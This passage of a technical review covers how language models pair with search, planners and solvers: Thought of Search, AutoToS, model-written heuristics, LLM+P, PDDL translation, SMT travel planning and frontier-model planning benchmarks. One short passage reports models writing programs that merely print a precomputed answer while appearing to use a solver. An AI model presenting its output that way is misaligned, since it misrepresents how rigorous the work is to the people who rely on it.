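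Katz and colleagues estimated how many calls each method would need for four complete datasets, applying the same limits to all of them:

| Dataset | Tasks | Tree of Thoughts | Reasoning via Planning | Thought of Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 Game | 1,362 | 102,000 | 245,000 | 2.2 |
| Mini Crosswords | 20 | 5,000 | 12,000 | 3.8 |
| Blocksworld | 502 | 201,000 | 482,000 | 3.8 |
| PrOntoQA | 4,000 | 600,000 | 1,440,000 | 2.6 |

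PrOntoQA consists of logic questions, in which a solution is a chain of rules that proves or disproves a statement. The figures for Thought of Search are measured averages and exclude the time a person spent reviewing the code. Those for the other methods are worst-case calculations. For example, Tree of Thoughts needs 5 × 5 calls at each of three levels in the 24 Game, or 75 per game. At the prices of the time, Reasoning via Planning would have cost about $14,000 for all four datasets. Cheaper models would reduce the cost, but the search would still be incomplete and its successor states unreliable.

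The crossword comparison is unfair to Tree of Thoughts, as Katz and colleagues partly acknowledge. They gave their search ten possible answers to each clue, always including the correct one, whereas Tree of Thoughts had to generate its own. A search algorithm can fit known words into a grid, but the task needs a language model to work out what the clues mean.

### One conversation per domain

Katz and colleagues described each problem to GPT-4 and asked for a successor function in Python, then for a goal test. A person who understood the problem reviewed the code and told the model about any mistakes. In Blocksworld, for instance, GPT-4 sometimes made a "shallow copy" of a state, which shares some data with the original, so moving a block in one also moves it in the other. The team repeated the procedure five times for each dataset and ran each pair of functions in a standard search.

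They reported 100% accuracy for all five pairs on all four datasets. In the 24 Game, breadth-first search solved 1,361 games and found no solution to the remaining one, which they counted as a correct answer. Searching all 1,362 games took two to seven seconds, about as long as one call to GPT-4. In PrOntoQA, the search answered all 4,000 questions with valid proofs, while Reasoning via Planning had answered 94.2% correctly and reached 78.8% accuracy on the proofs.

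### What makes each function sound or complete

Cao, Katz and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Thought of Search*, set out to replace the human reviewer with automatic tests, and for this they needed to define what a correct function is. A goal test is sound if it rejects every state that isn't a goal, and complete if it accepts every state that is. For the successor function, let T(s) be the set of all pairs (a, s′) such that action a is applicable in state s and leads to s′. The function is

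- sound if succ(s) ⊆ T(s), so that everything it lists is a real move;
- complete if succ(s) ⊇ T(s), so that it leaves no move out.

Each kind of error does different damage to the search:

| Error | Example in the 24 Game | What can happen |
|---|---|---|
| Unsound goal test | accepts [24, 1] | The search stops too early and returns an invalid plan |
| Incomplete goal test | rejects [24] | The search passes over solutions and may report that none exists |
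| Unsound successor function | turns [1, 1, 4, 6] into [6, 5] | The plan contains an impossible move |
| Incomplete successor function | omits [1, 4, 7] after [1, 1, 4, 6] | The search may miss every plan, or return a longer one |

A goal test that only checks whether the first number in the list is 24 will wrongly accept [24, 1]. The game isn't over, because the player still has to use the 1.

The jump from [1, 1, 4, 6] to [6, 5] loses a 1. Two of the models that Cao and colleagues tested wrote code that combines two numbers and then keeps only the numbers different from both. If such code adds 1 and 4, it also discards the other 1. In the game [1, 4, 6, 6], it could multiply 4 by 6, lose the second 6 and then multiply 24 by 1, reaching 24 with only three of the four numbers.

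An incomplete successor function doesn't always make the search incomplete. Katz and colleagues' example code always subtracts the smaller number from the larger, so it never produces [−5, 1, 4] from [1, 1, 4, 6] and is incomplete by the definition above. But every solvable puzzle has a solution without negative numbers. Replacing each intermediate result in a solution with its absolute value gives another calculation that uses the same numbers and reaches 24. Where the original added or subtracted two numbers, the new calculation either adds their absolute values or subtracts the smaller from the larger. Multiplication and division work as before.

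The goal test printed with that code has a more serious gap. The numbers 3, 3, 8 and 8 make 24 as 8 ÷ (3 − 8 ÷ 3), but a computer using standard floating-point arithmetic gets 23.99999999999999, and the test accepts only exactly 24. A search with this code would report that the game has no solution. The same error may explain the one game that Katz and colleagues counted as unsolvable.

### Tests instead of a reviewer

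The system of Cao and colleagues, AutoToS, needs someone to supply examples of goal and non-goal states, along with some states whose successors are known. It can also use a partial soundness test, a quick check that exposes obviously impossible moves. In the 24 Game, this test checks that each move leaves exactly one number fewer. AutoToS then works in four steps:

1. It asks the model for a successor function and a goal test.
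2. It runs the goal test on the examples. In the 24 Game, the function must accept [24] and reject five other lists, including [24, 1] and the empty list.
3. It runs a search on a few example tasks and watches for signs of unsoundness. Each call to a function must finish within a second, the successor function must not alter the state it receives, and every move must pass the partial soundness test. When the search finishes, AutoToS checks that it has really reached a goal.
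4. It compares the successor function's output with the known successors and looks for omissions.

After a failure, AutoToS sends the model the state that caused it and requests an explanation of the mistake and a corrected function. One such message lists ten missing successors of [1, 1, 4, 6], including [1, 4, 7] and [−5, 1, 4]. AutoToS then repeats the earlier tests where necessary, calling the model at most ten times per function.

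Cao and colleagues tried this on the four datasets from Thought of Search and on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a maze and can get them irretrievably stuck. They ran five models five times each and checked every solution independently, using VAL for Blocksworld and Sokoban. The following table gives the average percentage of tasks solved with the first code, after the soundness tests and after the completeness tests, with the partial soundness test switched on:

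| Domain | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3.1 405B | Llama 3.1 70B | DeepSeek-Coder-V2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 Game | 70 → 90 → 100 | 26 → 51 → 100 | 75 → 93 → 100 | 67 → 86 → 100 | 86 → 95 → 100 |
| Blocksworld | 100 → 100 → 100 | 0 → 21 → 83 | 0 → 86 → 86 | 0 → 64 → 79 | 53 → 100 → 100 |
| Mini Crosswords | 40 → 60 → 100 | 40 → 50 → 100 | 80 → 100 → 100 | 23 → 75 → 100 | 40 → 75 → 100 |
| PrOntoQA | 100 → 100 → 100 | 49 → 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 → 100 |
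| Sokoban | 76 → 93 → 93 | 0 → 73 → 97 | 36 → 36 → 73 | 0 → 41 → 82 | 56 → 76 → 96 |

The averages cover only the runs that reached each stage. The best run also matters, because an independent checker can identify it. It scored 100% for every model and domain except GPT-4o-mini in Blocksworld (83%) and Llama 3.1 70B in Sokoban (82%). GPT-4o needed an average of 2.0 to 5.8 calls per domain, where two is the minimum, and GPT-4o-mini needed 4.8 to 10. With a human reviewer, GPT-4 had needed 2.2 to 3.8.

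Automatic tests can therefore replace most of the reviewer's work on problems of this kind. The problems were small, though. Cao and colleagues chose only 11 Sokoban tasks, all solvable by a classical planner in under five seconds without a heuristic, because they wanted to measure the quality of the code and not the power of the search. People also had to write the tests and decide how to represent a state.

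### Bugs that pass the tests

Some final scores in the table are below 100%, even though the code had passed every test. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that "soundness and completeness cannot be guaranteed, even when all tests pass", because the tests may not cover every case. They also cannot guarantee that the code improves from one round to the next.

In Blocksworld, GPT-4o-mini and both Llama models wrote code for unstack that checked that the block was clear but not that the hand was empty. Suppose A is on B, B is on C, and the goal is to have C on B. The shortest valid plan has six steps: unstack A, put it down, unstack B, put it down, pick up C and stack it on B. With the faulty code, the hand can unstack B while still holding A. B then overwrites A in the state description, and A disappears. Because this skips the step of putting A down, breadth-first search finds an invalid five-step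 plan first and returns it.

The partial soundness test for Blocksworld cannot catch this bug, in which a block vanishes from the hand. The test checks that the number of clear blocks equals the number of blocks on the table, because every tower has one top and one bottom. Losing the held block doesn't change the towers, so the two numbers still match. Cao and colleagues report that further rounds of feedback often fixed the code anyway.

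Llama 3.1 70B made a worse mistake in Sokoban. Its code checked whether a square was a wall but not whether a box was already there, so the player could push one box into another. Without the partial soundness test, this code passed every other test but solved none of the 11 tasks. A simple check that no two objects share a square would have exposed the error the first time it occurred.

Running VAL on the finished plan doesn't restore completeness. In the Blocksworld example, VAL would reject the five-step plan at its second action, but the search would already have stopped without finding the valid plan that exists. Continuing the search would help here but not always, because the search records the states it has reached. If it first reaches a state through an impossible move, it will discard a valid path that reaches the same state later.

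Faulty code still has an advantage over a model that writes faulty plans, because the code fails in the same way every time. A task on which it fails can be added to the tests, and one correction fixes the code for the whole domain. Katz and colleagues count this among the strengths of their approach.

### Heuristics written by a model

Even with perfect functions, breadth-first search can only handle small tasks. The Blocksworld tasks in both studies had four or five blocks and at most 866 states each. Larger tasks need a heuristic, which a language model can also write.

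Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, did this for domains with a PDDL description. Their prompt contained the domain file, a small and a large example task, heuristics for two other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. They sent the prompt 25 times and received 25 different Python functions. They tried each function on 99 training tasks and kept the one that solved the most. They used greedy best-first search, which always continues from the state with the lowest heuristic estimate.

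DeepSeek R1 wrote a simple function for Blocksworld that adds 1 for each misplaced block in the goal, plus 2 for every block on top of that block. In the three-block task from the first section, A contributes 3 because C is on top of it, and B contributes 1. The estimate is therefore 4, although the shortest plan has six steps. In other states, the function overestimates the distance.

Such rough estimates worked well. The test set had 720 tasks from eight domains, most of them much larger than the training tasks, with up to 488 blocks in Blocksworld. Pyperplan, a teaching planner written in Python, solved 120 tasks without a heuristic, 243 with FF, a standard heuristic that works for any domain, and 373 with R1's functions. The best of six traditional heuristics in Fast Downward, a much faster planner written in C++, solved 324. Also in Fast Downward, a heuristic that other researchers had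 trained separately for each domain solved 371. All the model calls in the study cost about $7.

Results varied widely by domain and by model. R1's functions solved 66 of 90 Blocksworld tasks, while FF solved 24 in the same planner. In Floortile, R1's functions solved only 4 of 90 tasks and FF solved 10. A small model distilled from R1 wrote functions that, in 64.5% of cases, crashed on every training task. Its best functions solved only 214 test tasks, fewer than FF.

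### Why a bad estimate is harmless and bad pruning isn't

A mistake in a heuristic is much less serious than a mistake in a successor function, because the heuristic only decides which state the search expands next. Corrêa and colleagues let Pyperplan compute the successors and test the goal, so every path in the search consists of legal moves and every plan it returns is valid.

The heuristic doesn't affect completeness either, as long as it only changes the order in which states are explored. If the number of states is finite, the search still explores every reachable state before reporting that no plan exists, just as breadth-first search does, so it won't report this wrongly. A bad heuristic can make the search impractically slow, and the plan may not be the shortest. This argument assumes that the heuristic always returns a number and leaves the state unchanged, which a buggy program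 might not do.

But many planners also use the heuristic to prune: it returns infinity for a state from which the goal can't be reached, and the search discards that state for good. If it wrongly returns infinity, the search may lose every plan. In the three-block task, every valid plan passes through the state reached by unstack(C, A). If the heuristic returned infinity there, the search could only pick up B, stack it on C and take it off again. It would run out of states after exploring three of the 22 and report that the task has no solution.

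The prompt used by Corrêa and colleagues includes a checklist that asks for finite values on solvable states, but a model can ignore this, and training tasks may not reveal the error. R1's function for the Spanner domain shows a safer way to write a heuristic. In Spanner, a worker walks down a one-way corridor, collecting single-use spanners to tighten nuts at the end, so a worker who walks past too many can never finish. When the function finds too few spanners, it adds a large number to the estimate, which sends the state to the back of the queue without removing it. The search can still return to that state if the function has miscounted. *LeanPlan* (Pereira, Corrêa and colleagues, 2026) goes further and requires a machine-checked proof that the heuristic never overestimates, which rules out wrongly discarding a state that still has a plan of any realistic length.

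The argument for completeness also fails if the number of states is infinite. Suppose one action adds 1 to x, another adds 1 to y, and the goal is y = 1. If the estimates keep falling as x grows, greedy best-first search can increase x forever and never try the single step that solves the task. Breadth-first search would find that step immediately.

*Successor-Generator Planning with LLM-generated Heuristics* (Tuisov, Vernik and Shleyfman, 2025) tested heuristics from several models on numeric planning, where infinite state spaces are common. The search worked directly with a successor function and a goal test, as in Thought of Search. Breadth-first search solved 34 of 360 competition tasks within ten minutes each. Greedy search with up to ten heuristics per task from GPT-4.1 solved 247. The best single conventional heuristic solved 217, and a combination of six solved 295, although its designers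 had picked those six by their performance on the same tasks. Code could also express goals that are hard to write in PDDL, such as producing a twin prime above a given size.

Tuisov and colleagues, however, wrote all the successor functions and goal tests by hand because they considered language models too unreliable for that job. The AutoToS results suggest that models are more reliable than this, but they cover only five familiar problems with tests prepared in advance. Tuisov and colleagues had to cover twenty domains with numeric conditions or unusual rules. They accepted model-written code for the heuristic, where a mistake mainly slows the search, but not for the functions that determine whether a plan is valid.

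## Letting the model translate and a solver plan

Tuisov and colleagues wrote every successor function by hand. A classical planner needs no such code because it works out the successors and the goal test from a PDDL description. A language model can therefore translate the user's request into PDDL and leave the search to an existing planner, or translate it into constraints for a constraint solver. Supporters of this approach think language models translate much better than they search. The planner uses heuristics developed over decades and has its own guarantees, but those guarantees apply only to the task as the model described it.

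### One request from start to finish

Suppose someone tells a robot: "C is on top of A, and B is next to them. Build a tower with A at the top, B in the middle and C at the bottom." An expert has already written the Blocksworld domain file, with its four actions, so the model only has to write the problem file:

```
(:objects A B C)
(:init (on C A) (ontable A) (ontable B)
       (clear B) (clear C) (handempty))
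(:goal (and (on A B) (on B C)))
```

To write this file, the model has to reword the request and also add missing facts from common sense. The request leaves out the table, the fact that the hand is empty, and the fact that nothing is on B or C.

A planner such as Fast Downward reads both files and returns the six-step plan from the first section, starting with unstack(C, A) and put-down(C). The model then translates the plan back into English: "I'll put C on the table, B on C and A on B." A robot can skip this last step and carry out the actions directly.

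### What the system inherits from the solver

Even with a sound and complete planner, small mistakes in the two files can make the answer wrong for the blocks on the table.

If the model leaves out (ontable B), the robot can never pick up B, because pick-up requires that fact and unstack requires B to be on another block. The planner correctly reports that the formal task has no solution, although the real one takes six steps.

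A missing precondition instead lets through a plan that can't work. Suppose the domain file omits clear(x) from pick-up, so the hand can take a block from under others. The shortest plans now have four steps, such as pick-up(B), stack(B, C), pick-up(A), stack(A, B). In the final state A is on B, B is on C and C is still on A, so no block is on the table. Both goal atoms hold, and VAL would accept the plan if it read the same domain file.

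The missing fact at least causes a visible failure, so the system can ask the model to try again. The impossible tower is harder to detect because the solver returns a plan that looks like any other. Such mistakes are common enough that Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, call writing the formal description the bottleneck.

### LLM+P and model-written domains

Liu, Jiang and colleagues built this pipeline in *LLM+P* (2023). An expert supplies the domain file, and the prompt includes one small example task with its PDDL translation. In one of their problems, a robot has to rearrange a tower of five blocks. When they asked GPT-4 for a plan, it put b3 on b5 and two steps later tried to put b2 there as well. When they asked for PDDL without an example, GPT-4 left out the fact that b1 was on the table and invented a predicate called "empty". With the example in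 the prompt, it wrote a correct file, and the planner found a 12-step plan.

They then tested 20 tasks in each of seven domains. The table gives the percentage for which each method found a valid plan, whether or not it was the shortest:

| Domain | GPT-4 alone | LLM+P |
|---|---|---|
| Barman | 0 | 100 |
| Blocksworld | 30 | 90 |
| Floortile | 0 | 0 |
| Grippers | 50 | 100 |
| Storage | 25 | 85 |
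| Termes | 0 | 20 |
| Tyreworld | 15 | 90 |

LLM+P solved 97 of the 140 tasks, and GPT-4 alone solved 24. Without the example in the prompt, LLM+P solved none. Most of LLM+P's failures came from faulty problem files, often with a missing fact that made the task unsolvable. In Floortile, where robots paint a grid of tiles, the problem files GPT-4 wrote left tiles disconnected.

In *Leveraging Pre-trained Large Language Models to Construct and Utilize World Models* (2023), Guan, Sreedharan and colleagues had GPT-4 write the domain file too. GPT-4 wrote the preconditions and effects of one action at a time and added any new predicates to a shared list. It then went through all the actions again with the full list, because a predicate added late can reveal a gap in an earlier action. For example, GPT-4 may leave out the possibility that a cupboard is closed until it has described how to open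 one.

People who knew PDDL found 59 errors in the 41 actions. Only three were syntax errors, which VAL can detect. The rest were mistakes about the world, such as letting a household robot pick up an object with other things stacked on it. GPT-4 corrected all of them, but only after people pointed them out in ordinary English.

The team then used the corrected domains in two ways, which allows a direct comparison between a planner and the LLM-Modulo loop. Fast Downward used them to solve 95% of the household tasks and all the Logistics tasks. GPT-4 wrote plans itself, with up to eight rounds of feedback from VAL, which checked the plans against the same domains. It solved 48% of the household tasks and 33% of the Logistics tasks. The planner's few failures all came from goals that GPT-4 had mistranslated. GPT-4 was a weak planner by today's standards, so the gap would probably be smaller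 now, but giving a complete description to a planner instead of a checker has a clear advantage.

### Travel planning with a constraint solver

Some plans are more naturally described as a set of choices under constraints than as a sequence of actions with preconditions. Planning a holiday, for example, means choosing a flight, a hotel and some restaurants, subject to rules about dates and money. Hao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Can Solve Real-World Planning Rigorously with Formal Verification Tools*, therefore translated requests from the TravelPlanner benchmark into input for an SMT ("satisfiability modulo theories") solver. An SMT solver decides whether a set of constraints can all hold together and, if they can, returns values that satisfy them.

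The language model first lists in English the steps needed to state the problem, then turns each step into Python code. A five-day trip to two cities, for example, involves three journeys. If the code numbers the days from 0 to 4 and calls the travel days d₀, d₁ and d₂, the constraints are

d₀ = 0, d₂ = 4 and d₀ < d₁ < d₂.

The solver may choose day 1, 2 or 3 for the middle journey. Other code looks up flights, hotels and prices and adds constraints on them. The researchers wrote the three worked examples in the prompt by hand, and acknowledge that preparing such material takes time.

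Hao and colleagues say the method is guaranteed to find a plan if one exists, because the solver is sound and complete. Their results show how much this depends on the translation. All 1,000 test requests had a solution, but with Claude 3 Opus the method produced no plan for 46 of them and a plan that broke a rule for 15, leaving 939 that passed every check. The solver's 30-minute limit explains only part of the shortfall, since 1.3% of requests exceeded it. With GPT-4 the pass rate was 90.2%, and it rose to 97.0% when the model first summarised each request in a fixed format.

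These are high scores for 2024, when GPT-4 passed only 4.4% of the same requests by answering directly. A good checking loop does about as well. On the validation requests, Mind Evolution passed 95.6%, compared with the 93.3% that Hao and colleagues reached without the summary and the 98.9% they reached with it. Unlike the loop, the solver can also show that a request is impossible, at least as it is written in the code.

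When no plan satisfies a request, the solver can return an unsatisfiable core, a subset of the constraints that cannot all be met together. Hao and colleagues use this core to repair the request. In one case, it showed that the first flight was invalid. The language model checked the flights, found none from St. Petersburg to Rockford, searched for destinations that did have flights and suggested one. The traveller can accept a suggestion, refuse it or state a preference. The model then edits the code and runs the solver again.

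To test this, the team wrote 39 impossible requests for trips at Christmas, most with more than one conflict, and simulated six kinds of traveller. One accepted every suggestion, and each of the others refused to change one thing, such as the budget or the airline. The system reached a feasible plan in 79% of cases within ten rounds and 82% within twenty. When the model wasn't given the solver's reasons, success within ten rounds fell to 64%. Without the solver, the success rate was 25%, but that version had only one round.

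The repair depends on the code being correct, though. If the code misstates a price or leaves out a flight, the core will include a conflict that doesn't exist, and the traveller may give up something they could have had.

### Agents that revise their own PDDL

Recent systems write the domain and the problem without an expert and keep revising them. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a model first summarises the request as structured data and writes both PDDL files. A planner tries to solve the task, and a validator checks the files. A coordinating model uses their output to pick an "agent", another call to the model with a particular job, such as repairing syntax or looking for missing constraints. It can also write a new prompt for a problem that none of the prepared agents covers. After at most four rounds, a final call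 translates the plan into English.

The team tested the system on PlanBench, a collection of classical planning tasks, with 50 tasks per domain and three runs. Two of the domains are disguised versions of Blocksworld and Logistics. The table gives success rates in per cent:

| Domain | GPT-5.4 alone | GPT-5.4 with agents | Gemini 3 Flash alone | Gemini 3 Flash with agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depots | 21.3 | 90.0 | 99.2 | 99.0 |
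| Logistics | 49.3 | 100.0 | 96.8 | 97.5 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 33.3 | 100.0 | 97.0 | 97.3 |
| Obfuscated Logistics | 7.3 | 100.0 | 97.5 | 97.3 |

With the planner's help, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash both average about 98%. Without it, GPT-5.4 averages 28% and Gemini 3 Flash 98%, which explains almost all the difference in how much they benefit. A model that already solves nearly every problem gains no coverage from a planner, but it does get a plan that is valid for an explicit description of the problem.

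These scores need some caution because another language model, GPT-5-mini, judged whether each plan matched the reference answer. When it judged the same GPT-5.4 results three times, the success rate on a single task varied by up to 12 percentage points. The differences for Gemini, all below one point, are therefore meaningless, but the gains for GPT-5.4 are far too large to be an artefact of the judge.

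Translation can also make a capable model worse. On Sokoban puzzles with long corridors, Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 78% alone to 20% with the agents, and Gemini 3 Flash from 76% to 68%. But the agents helped on Floortile, where LLM+P had failed completely. On La Malfa and colleagues' own set of Floortile tasks, GPT-4o rose from 0% to 44% and GPT-5-mini from 26% to 69%.

*PDDLCoder* (Laule, Hauswirth and colleagues, 2026) lets a single agent choose at each step whether to edit the PDDL files, check their syntax, run Fast Downward, or have a second model check whether the resulting plan makes sense. The second model is given the original description but not the PDDL. The agent starts with action names but no preconditions or effects. Using DeepSeek v4 Flash, the system solved 95 of 106 tasks, while the same model writing plans directly solved 79 and failed on every task with more than 100 objects.

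Of the 11 remaining tasks, the system found no plan for two and a wrong plan for nine. In LLM+P, which had no repair loop, most failures were unsolvable tasks. A loop that responds to "no plan found" removes many of these failures, so those that remain are mostly wrong plans, which are harder to detect. Having a second model read the plan helps, since the number of wrong plans rose from 9 to 28 without this check. But the second model is also a language model, so its approval doesn't make the system sound.

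Scheduling and other constraint problems are a harder test for translation. *A Reality Check of Language Models as Formalizers on Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (Amonkar, Kayan and colleagues, 2025) compared direct answers with generated programs for six models on four kinds of problem. Translation did worse than direct answering in 15 of the 24 combinations of model and problem. Revising the programs removed most crashes and most cases of "no plan", but wrong plans persisted, usually because the program misstated a constraint, for instance by ending someone's availability at 16:00 instead of 18:00.

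Some programs contained no constraints. The model had worked out an answer in its reasoning and written a program that printed it. Such a program looks like a formal method, but it has none of a solver's guarantees because it never uses a solver. Anyone relying on those guarantees has to check that the generated code states the problem and leaves the solver to find the solution.

### Is translation too small a role?

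Kambhampati and colleagues object that this approach treats language models as "glorified translators" and wastes their broad knowledge. It also keeps the two limits of classical planners that LLM-Modulo was meant to avoid: their formal language and their search.

In LLM+P's tests on Barman, where a robot mixes cocktails, a version of Fast Downward that guarantees the shortest plan solved only 4 of 20 tasks within 200 seconds. A version without that guarantee solved all 20 from the same files, so the translations were good enough and the search was the obstacle. *TESS* (2026) likewise notes that most systems that generate PDDL are still limited to small classical problems and struggle with many objects.

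Some evidence also supports the complaint about language. Guan and colleagues included some household requests that specified an order, such as bringing a fork before a plate. The predicates in the domain file couldn't express this, yet the plans GPT-4 wrote directly all followed the order, even when they failed for other reasons. The planner also produced odd steps that no rule forbade, such as leaving a knife on a toaster. The translators in Trip.com's tests had similar trouble with vague wishes.

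Huang, Mohan and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints*, added one-sentence requirements to standard tasks, such as that whoever moves the red block must move the yellow one immediately afterwards. The constraint syntax in PDDL3, a later version of PDDL, can't express this requirement. Such additions roughly halved performance across four formal languages. They also hurt models that wrote plans directly, so the formal language can't be the only cause.

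Defenders of translation can answer that a richer description often solves the problem. To make the robot bring the fork before the plate, the model can add a predicate fork-delivered, make it an effect of bringing the fork, and make it a precondition of bringing the plate. Any classical planner can then enforce the order. In *LLMs as Planning Modelers*, a review of about 80 works, Tantakoun, Zhu and Muise (2025) also treat translation as a substantial job. They consider building the formal model a more promising use of language models than planning, because the expert time this takes has long been a major obstacle to using planners.

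The two sides agree on more than the phrase "glorified translators" suggests. Kambhampati co-wrote the study by Guan and colleagues, and LLM-Modulo can also use model-written descriptions. The remaining disagreement is about requests that people can check piece by piece but can't describe completely.

A translator should at least recognise when a request can't be expressed in the domain it is given. Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026), in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, tested this with 90 goals written by employees of their company, mostly for video games and standard planning domains. Half of the goals were impossible to express in the domain provided. With early versions of the prompt, models often produced a PDDL goal anyway. Once the prompt listed possible reasons for refusing, six models each wrongly translated only two to four of the 45 inexpressible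 goals. In those cases, a planner could return a valid plan for something the user hadn't asked for.

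## Letting a frontier model plan by itself

Researchers developed the three approaches described so far when language models planned badly. The most capable recent models, called frontier models, plan much better. Some results suggest that they could write the plan themselves, with a validator such as VAL rejecting invalid plans at the end. Nobody would then have to build critics, search code or a translation pipeline.

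### From GPT-4 to o1

The early pessimism had a solid basis. In 2023, Valmeekam and colleagues found that only about 12% of GPT-4's plans were valid on average across the domains they tested. GPT-4 solved about a third of the 600 small Blocksworld tasks when the prompt described them in English, but only 106 when the prompt used PDDL. By comparison, 39 of 50 people solved a randomly chosen task. Fine-tuning the older GPT-3 on 1,000 solved tasks raised the number it solved from 6 to only 122.

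Renaming the symbols removed almost all of this success. Drew McDermott had introduced such disguised domains at the 1998 planning competition to check that the planners worked for any domain. With misleading names such as "attack" and "feast", GPT-4 solved one task in 600, and with random strings it solved none. Valmeekam and colleagues concluded that its earlier successes came from matching patterns, because reasoning should still work when the names change.

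Sel, Jia and Jin (2025), in *LLMs Can Plan Only If We Tell Them*, replied that the pessimism was premature and that external verifiers take a lot of work to build. Their prompts contain worked examples of a search, including wrong turns and backtracking, and restate the current state at intervals so that the model doesn't lose track of it. They report that these prompts beat the human score of 78% in Blocksworld without an external verifier. Choosing the wrong turns sensibly made little difference in the 24 Game, where examples that jumped at random between failed attempts before reaching a solution led to a score of 70%, against 71% for examples based on human intuition.

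Models trained to reason at length made a bigger difference. In *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024) found that o1-preview solved 97.8% of the same 600 Blocksworld tasks. The best conventional model they tested, Llama 3.1 405B, solved 62.6%. o1-preview solved 52.8% when the names were misleading and 37.3% when they were random strings. But on 110 larger tasks that need at least 20 steps, it solved only 23.6%, even with the ordinary names. Fast Downward solved all 600 of the original tasks in about a tenth of a second each, while o1-preview took 40 seconds on average.

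The gap was wider on more varied tasks. *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?* (Goebel and Zips, 2025) compared nine models with Fast Downward on 93 problems from five competition domains. The best two models, o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in thinking mode, each solved 63.4%, while Fast Downward solved all but two. The models did well at stacking blocks and running lifts but struggled with mixing cocktails and tidying a house, where a robot has to keep track of what it is holding and what is in the way.

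### A contest on 360 new tasks

The comparison that most changed this picture first appeared as *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025). It uses eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. For each domain, the team generated 45 tasks similar in size to the competition's. Because the tasks were new, the models were unlikely to have seen them in training. The smallest Blocksworld tasks have five blocks, as many as the largest ones in the 2023 tests of GPT-4.

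Each model received one prompt per task, containing the PDDL files, a checklist of common mistakes and two solved examples from other domains. It had one attempt and no tools, so it couldn't write a search program and run it. A task counted as solved only if VAL accepted the plan.

The baseline was LAMA, a classical planner that guides its search partly with landmarks, which are facts that every valid plan must make true at some point. LAMA had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task on a single processor core. It solved 204 of the 360 tasks, and GPT-5 solved 205.

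In the later version, *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa and colleagues added newer models and two more classical planners. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 tasks, and Scorpion Maidu, a more recent planner than LAMA, solved 234. With one attempt per task, a lead of 11 is so small that a second run might reverse it. But even a tie would have seemed very unlikely two or three years earlier.

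The next table gives the first version's results by domain. Where a cell has two numbers, the second is the score on the same tasks after the team replaced every name with a random string.

| Domain (45 tasks each) | LAMA | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 28 | 21 → 12 | 21 → 28 | 19 → 3 |
| Childsnack | 18 | 38 → 33 | 38 → 25 | 33 → 28 |
| Floortile | 10 | 10 → 3 | 6 → 5 | 5 → 0 |
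| Miconic | 45 | 35 → 28 | 23 → 9 | 27 → 14 |
| Rovers | 34 | 14 → 10 | 6 → 8 | 9 → 5 |
| Sokoban | 21 | 15 → 7 | 9 → 5 | 10 → 0 |
| Spanner | 15 | 45 → 38 | 30 → 39 | 38 → 34 |
| Transport | 33 | 27 → 21 | 22 → 27 | 16 → 9 |
| Total | 204 | 205 → 152 | 155 → 146 | 157 → 93 |

### Models and planners solve different tasks

GPT-5 and LAMA solved almost the same number of tasks overall, but they did well in different domains. In Childsnack, which is about making sandwiches for children with allergies, and in Spanner, GPT-5 solved 83 of 90 tasks and LAMA solved 33. In the other six domains, LAMA solved 171 and GPT-5 solved 122.

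Spanner is hard for LAMA because one of its heuristics, like many classical ones, estimates the distance to the goal by ignoring everything that actions delete. Under that simplification, a worker who walks down the one-way corridor is also still at the previous location, and a used spanner still works. The estimate therefore gets no worse when the worker leaves spanners behind, and the search can spend a long time on states from which the goal is unreachable. A person who reads the rules would pick up every spanner on the way. A model that finds this strategy needs no search, which may be why GPT-5 solved all 45 tasks.

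LAMA's biggest win was in Rovers, where up to 29 vehicles have to collect samples, take pictures and send back data. It also won in Sokoban, where one wrong push can make a puzzle unsolvable, so it usually helps to try many possibilities.

Language models and classical planners have different strengths, so using both works better than choosing one. A user who ran GPT-5 and LAMA on every task would have had a valid plan for at least 257 of them, more than either Gemini 3.1 Pro or Scorpion Maidu solved alone.

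### Long plans and their cost

Several of the models' valid plans have more than 500 steps, and one in the later version has 1,729. If errors were independent, a model would need an error rate of about one in 2,500 steps or lower to have an even chance of completing a plan that long.

Length alone doesn't make a task difficult, though. In Miconic, a lift takes passengers to their floors, and repeating the same short routine for each passenger always works. A plan for 470 passengers is very long, but writing it requires keeping track of many steps accurately more than it requires search.

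The models also use far more computing power than LAMA, which needs one processor core. DeepSeek R1 has 671 billion parameters and needs an estimated 1,000 GiB or more of GPU memory. Corrêa and colleagues paid about $100 for GPT-5's answers to the 720 original and renamed tasks, or 14 cents each, and about one cent each for R1's. These prices hardly matter for a single difficult problem, but they would add up for a warehouse that replans every few seconds.

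### The same tasks under other names

After random renaming, the stack action from the first section might look like this:

```
(:action kq3
  :parameters (?x ?y)
  :precondition (and (v8r ?x) (j2m ?y))
  :effect (and (w5t ?x ?y) (j2m ?x) (z1d)
               (not (v8r ?x)) (not (j2m ?y))))
```

The logic is identical, and LAMA's results don't change. GPT-5 lost 53 of its 205 tasks and R1 lost 64 of its 157. These losses are much smaller than GPT-4's in 2023, even though the tasks were much harder, so the newer models clearly depend less on familiar words.

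Gemini 2.5 Pro solved only nine fewer tasks overall, because gains in some domains offset losses in others. It solved 14 fewer tasks in Miconic and 13 fewer in Childsnack, but nine more in Spanner and seven more in Blocksworld. It also used many more reasoning tokens on the renamed tasks. The extra reasoning may explain some of the gains, and with one attempt per task, chance probably explains some of the rest.

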